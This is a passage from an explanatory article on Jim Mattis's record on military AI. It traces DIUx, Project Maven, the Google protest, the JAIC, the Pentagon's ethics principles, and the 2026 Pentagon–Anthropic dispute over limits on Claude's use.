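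His answer on the flight in 2018 was mostly about whether war would stay human and unpredictable, while here he was asking how a war ends. Fear of further losses is one of the main reasons governments negotiate, so a government that loses only machines may fight for longer. But this worry applies fully only if both sides fight with machines and neither can reach the other's people, because people attacked by robots would still be afraid, just as they are when attacked by drones.

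He also told Vickers that technology had got ahead of the "legislators, poets, philosophers and lawyers" who used to set the rules for it. That remark is much closer to Kissinger's essay than the memo's language about leadership was. He had got no further on the nature of war in three years, and said "I don't have the answers," almost exactly as he had on the plane.

### Did Mattis co-write an essay on AI?

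Someone might mistake several documents for an AI essay by Mattis. The most likely is Kissinger's essay, because Mattis quoted it, but Kissinger is its only named author. Kissinger later wrote about AI with others, mainly Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. Mattis did not co-author any of those pieces on Kissinger's list.

Another candidate is the Atlantic Council paper, which has a foreword by Ashton Carter, Mattis's predecessor as secretary of defense. Carter says he worked to bring AI into American defense strategy.

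Mattis did co-write an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, but it was about alliances. Schake, Mattis and colleagues (2020) argue in *Defense In Depth* that the United States cannot protect itself without other countries' help. The essay's opening paragraphs mention the "rapid dispersion of technologies" but not AI. The passages that Sisk (2020) quotes in *Mattis Calls on Biden to Scrap 'America First' Policy* do not mention AI either. They are about Afghanistan, China and the damage done by "America first." Joe Felter, one of the co-authors, helped design the Stanford class on war and new technology where Mattis spoke a few weeks later, which might have added to the confusion.

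Mattis and Felter also wrote *Getting the Quad Right Is Biden's Most Important Job* with the historian Michael Auslin. The article is about the partnership between the United States, Japan, India and Australia, and is the only one on Mattis's author page at Foreign Policy. His Hoover Institution biography lists two books, the memoir *Call Sign Chaos* and a collection on American attitudes to the military that he co-edited. He wrote the memoir with Bing West, another former Marine, and told the Council on Foreign Relations that it was about what he had learned in the Marine Corps.

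He also did not sign a March 5, 2026 letter to Congress objecting to the Pentagon's threat to designate the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026) lists 35 signers, including retired generals and admirals and three former secretaries of the Navy or Air Force, but no former secretary of defense. The fact that he didn't sign is not evidence of what he thought about the dispute.

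A search of Kissinger's article list, the *Foreign Policy* author page, the Hoover biography and coverage of the *Foreign Affairs* essay found no essay on AI that Mattis co-wrote. He could have published one elsewhere, but the reported memo is the only document mainly about AI that these sources attribute to him.

Mattis never said one of the quotations about AI attributed to him. In February 2019, an Axios journalist gave two sentences from a real news story to a new text-writing program from OpenAI and published what it wrote next. In Axios' *AI wrote this story*, Defense Secretary Mattis tells the Senate Armed Services Committee that the president has directed him to study "our strategy toward a world of artificial intelligence." Axios warned readers at the top that the program had invented all the quotes and facts after the introduction. The story is also set just after the executive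 order of February 11, when Mattis had been out of office for six weeks. The quotation would otherwise be easy to believe, because it resembles, with the roles reversed, the real episode in which Mattis reportedly asked the president for a strategy.

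## Pentagon AI programs under Mattis and what became of them

Mattis could only ask the president for a national strategy, but he had direct authority over the Pentagon's own AI programs. He started none of the three best-known ones. His predecessor, Ash Carter, founded DIUx in 2015, and Mattis's deputies Robert Work and Patrick Shanahan signed the orders that created Project Maven and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, respectively. A deputy secretary runs the department from day to day and signs many such orders, so these signatures don't show that Mattis was uninterested. He could have stopped any of these programs, but he supported the department's AI work in Silicon Valley and before Congress.

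### DIUx and the West Coast trip of August 2017

Carter set up the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental in Mountain View, California, to reach technology companies that avoided the Pentagon, partly because its ordinary contracts took so long to win. The unit used "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most federal purchasing rules. It published a short description of a military problem, and companies answered with a few pages or slides. It then invited the most promising companies to pitch and negotiated an agreement for a prototype, aiming to finish within two or three months. If the prototype worked, the armed forces could order it in quantity from the same company without a new competition.

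The speed somewhat reduced competition. In May 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which hears complaints about federal contracts, upheld Oracle's protest against a large cloud-computing order that followed a DIUx prototype. The Army had not told companies competing for the prototype that it might lead to a production order.

When Mattis visited DIUx in August 2017, it had committed about $100 million to 45 contracts, a tiny amount compared with the Pentagon's annual spending of roughly $600 billion. Its future had seemed uncertain because the previous administration had started it, but Mattis praised Carter for creating it and predicted that its influence would grow. He also said AI had "got to be better integrated" by the Pentagon, since he saw many of the greatest advances in private industry on the West Coast. ExecutiveGov, which took the remarks from *Wired*, adds that the White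 House had proposed more money for the unit.

Mattis visited Google on the same trip. The Department of Defense's official account, *Secretary of Defense Jim Mattis visits Google Headquarters*, lists AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity as the subjects of his meeting with the company's leaders. Google joined Project Maven about a month later. The account does not mention Maven, and despite the suggestive timing, there is no good evidence that Mattis helped arrange the contract.

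Patrick Shanahan dropped "Experimental" from the unit's name in August 2018, on the grounds that it was no longer an experiment. DIU has since gained the standing Mattis predicted. In 2023 Secretary Lloyd Austin had it report directly to him, and Congress gave it nearly $1 billion for 2024.

### Project Maven

Robert Work, who had been deputy secretary under President Obama and stayed on under Mattis until July 2017, created Project Maven with a memo of April 26, 2017. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and the program was meant to help. Budget documents that the Center for Public Integrity examined in 2018 describe software to "detect, classify, and track objects" in the footage. Developers trained the software on images in which people had labeled objects such as vehicles and buildings. It then marked similar objects in new video, so that analysts could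 check those moments instead of watching all the footage. The military first used it in the campaign against the Islamic State.

Maven had $70 million in 2017, and the Pentagon asked for more than $93 million for fiscal year 2019. The Pentagon also wanted to eventually put the software on the drones' sensors, to process video as they recorded it. The Center for Public Integrity warned that this might let the machines make decisions for themselves. Maven was building software to recognize targets, which an autonomous weapon has to do, but such a weapon would also have to decide whether to attack them.

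Maven also slightly weakens Mattis's argument on the plane in February 2018 that drones keep many people involved. By then his department had begun using software to do some of the analysis of drone video, although people still decided what to do with the results.

### The Google protest

Google, a subcontractor on Maven, supplied machine-learning tools for analyzing the images. It said the contract was worth about $9 million. After news of the work spread inside the company, employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when *The New York Times* published it on April 4, 2018, and eventually had about 4,000.

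"We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," the employees wrote. Google's managers had assured them that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The employees replied that once the military had the software, it could easily use it to help with such tasks, and that Google could not pass the moral responsibility to its customer. They also expected the work to damage the company's reputation and make hiring harder.

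The Pentagon answered that the program was harmless and poorly explained. General Stephen Wilson, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, described Maven as picture processing. He said a trained analyst might be right 75 percent of the time, while an average computer could handle 1,000 pictures a minute with 99 percent accuracy, the Center for Public Integrity reported. He gave no source for these figures, and software that does well on clear photographs may do much worse on shaky video of people who are hiding.

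In their letter, the employees objected to the purpose of the analysis, so Wilson's numbers, even if right, would not answer their objection. More accurate software would be more useful for choosing whom to strike. A better reply would have been that armies will carry out strikes anyway and that better identification could spare bystanders. That would depend on whether commanders used the extra capacity to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets.

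On June 1, 2018, Google told its staff that it would not renew its Maven contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons but allowed other military work. That October it withdrew from the competition for the Pentagon's main cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles. The protest changed Google's business for several years but had little effect on what the military could do, because the Pentagon found other suppliers for Maven.

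### What Mattis told the Senate

Mattis gave his fullest account of what he was doing about AI at a defense budget hearing on April 26, 2018, three weeks after the Google letter became public (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Budget Posture*, 2018). Senator Gary Peters of Michigan said that technologies such as AI would radically change warfare and asked about plans for a joint AI center. Mattis called it "probably one of the leading efforts we have."

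Mattis said the department was paying for a number of separate AI projects, some of which had yet to produce anything he would call an output. It had taken him several months to identify them all. The deputy secretary and the chief management officer were now pulling the projects together, and he wanted results in three to six months, not three years. When Peters asked what the committee could do to help, Mattis had no request yet and said, "I think we need to get our act together."

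This is good evidence that Mattis took a personal interest in organizing the department's AI work before Shanahan signed the order for the JAIC, but not that AI was his first concern. In his opening statement he listed it fourth among ten technologies, and later in the hearing he told Senator Ted Cruz that hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, were the "number one priority" among developing technologies. Peters's question also gave him an opening to repeat the doubts about the nature of war that he had voiced two months earlier, but he didn't.

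Two other answers relate to AI less directly. Senator Martin Heinrich questioned a plan to award a single company a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Mattis replied that the department's data was spread across too many separate data banks for front-line commanders to get information quickly. Machine learning needs usable data, so the cloud plan was arguably as important for military AI as any explicit AI program. Microsoft won the contract in 2019, but the Pentagon canceled it in 2021 after long litigation. Mattis also backed a bill to tighten the screening of foreign investment in American technology companies. He insisted that it "has got to be a whole-of-government" effort, with roles for Treasury, Commerce and other departments. A few weeks later, he reportedly made much the same case to the president about AI.

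### The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

Shanahan ordered the creation of the JAIC on June 27, 2018. Its job was to get AI into use faster, run a few large projects that several services needed, and build shared data, tools and standards so that each service would not have to develop its own. The services and agencies had to bring it any AI project that cost more than $15 million a year. This rule was meant to address the problem Mattis had described to Peters, because the JAIC could spot duplicates if it saw all the large projects.

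Mattis had given the Senate two accounts of who would be in charge. He told Peters that the deputy secretary and the chief management officer were organizing the work. Later in the same hearing, he told Senator Tim Scott that Michael Griffin, the under secretary for research and engineering, was responsible for "joint artificial intelligence efforts." Shanahan instead put the center under the chief information officer, Dana Deasy. The plan was evidently still unsettled in April.

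The first director was Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan of the Air Force, who is not related to Patrick Shanahan and had previously run Project Maven. His first projects were modest. One predicted when helicopter parts would fail, and another mapped wildfires from the air. They were sensible choices for a new office because mistakes would have fairly minor consequences and the results would be easy to check, but they were far from the war on automatic pilot that Mattis had imagined.

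The center could review the services' projects but did not control their budgets, and researchers at the RAND Corporation concluded in 2019 that it lacked the authority to do its job. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the center with several data and software offices to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The JAIC had lasted less than four years, but its successor kept most of its tasks.

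### From Mattis's departure to 2025

The Pentagon released a summary of its first AI strategy on February 12, 2019, six weeks after Mattis left. The strategy dates from 2018, so most of the work on it was presumably done under him. The summary made the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) the focal point of the department's efforts and promised that the United States would lead in military ethics and AI safety.

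The details of that promise came from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside experts that Carter had created in 2016 with Eric Schmidt as chairman. Department leaders asked the board in 2018 to propose ethical principles for AI. The board proposed them in October 2019, and Secretary Mark Esper adopted a version of them in February 2020. The adopted principles require military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

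The last of these principles comes closest to Mattis's worry. People can switch off a governable system if it starts to behave in ways they did not intend. Mattis had supposed that some human would always open the garage door and let the machines out. This principle requires that someone also be able to stop them, which is a considerably higher standard. But the principles are policy, not law, so a later secretary can change them. In 2026 the Pentagon merged the board that wrote them with an older science board.

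Maven has lasted longer than the JAIC and now handles much more than drone video. Its best-known part is the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps officers find and follow targets. The software company Palantir runs the system under a Pentagon contract worth up to $480 million when it was awarded in 2024, a limit the Pentagon raised to about $1.3 billion the next year. By 2026 the military was also using Anthropic's language model Claude to analyze intelligence through Maven.

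### The dispute with Anthropic

Pete Hegseth, the current secretary, issued a new AI strategy in January 2026. It predicts that AI will redefine the "character of military affairs." Mattis's defense strategy took the same orthodox position, which is more cautious than his remarks on the plane.

Hegseth was less cautious about military uses of AI. That month he directed the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Its terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion. On February 24 Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three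 days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on February 26.

The new wording would have allowed some lawful uses that Anthropic's terms ruled out, since American policy requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's position has some merit, because elected governments normally decide how their armed forces fight, and a commander would not want to find out in the middle of a war that a supplier objected. Anthropic could reply that a company may choose what it sells and that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else.

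Besides buying from another supplier, the Pentagon banned Claude. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered it removed within 180 days. Defense contractors also had to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers, and the results so far conflict. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one of the designations unlawful. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the judge found the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticizing its views on AI. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared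 that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary.

Such a fear could apply to almost any company that updates its software and has views about how customers should use it. Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on October 13. Seventeen former officials from both parties later asked the full appeals court to reconsider, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, in *DefenseScoop*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argued on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

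The Pentagon was still moving its classified work from Claude to other models when the order's 180-day deadline passed in early September. In October the BBC learned that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon had arranged other suppliers in May through agreements with several AI companies, and a presidential memorandum on AI followed in June.

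### Who refused, and what they refused

The Google protest of 2018 and the Anthropic dispute of 2026 both involved a technology company, the Pentagon and Maven, but they differed in who refused. At Google the refusal came from employees, whose managers had taken and defended the contract and gave it up only under pressure from them. At Anthropic the chief executive refused on the company's behalf.

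The Google employees also refused much more. They wanted no part in war at all, and they objected to software that analyzed drone video but left every decision to people. Anthropic was willing to do military work and refused only to drop two restrictions. Claude was analyzing intelligence through Maven, which is close to what the Google employees had protested. Yet the government punished Anthropic much more severely. Google let a contract expire and remained free to bid for others, while Anthropic lost all its Pentagon business and its place in other contractors' Pentagon work.

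The most likely explanation is that the Pentagon's demands had changed. In 2018 it wanted Google's help with one project and could find that help elsewhere. By 2026 it wanted its suppliers to give up any say over lawful uses, and even a narrow exception challenged that rule. Google had also changed its position, removing from its principles in February 2025 the pledge not to build AI for weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that Google's Gemini model was already in the Pentagon's AI portal when Grok and ChatGPT were added on August 31, 2026.
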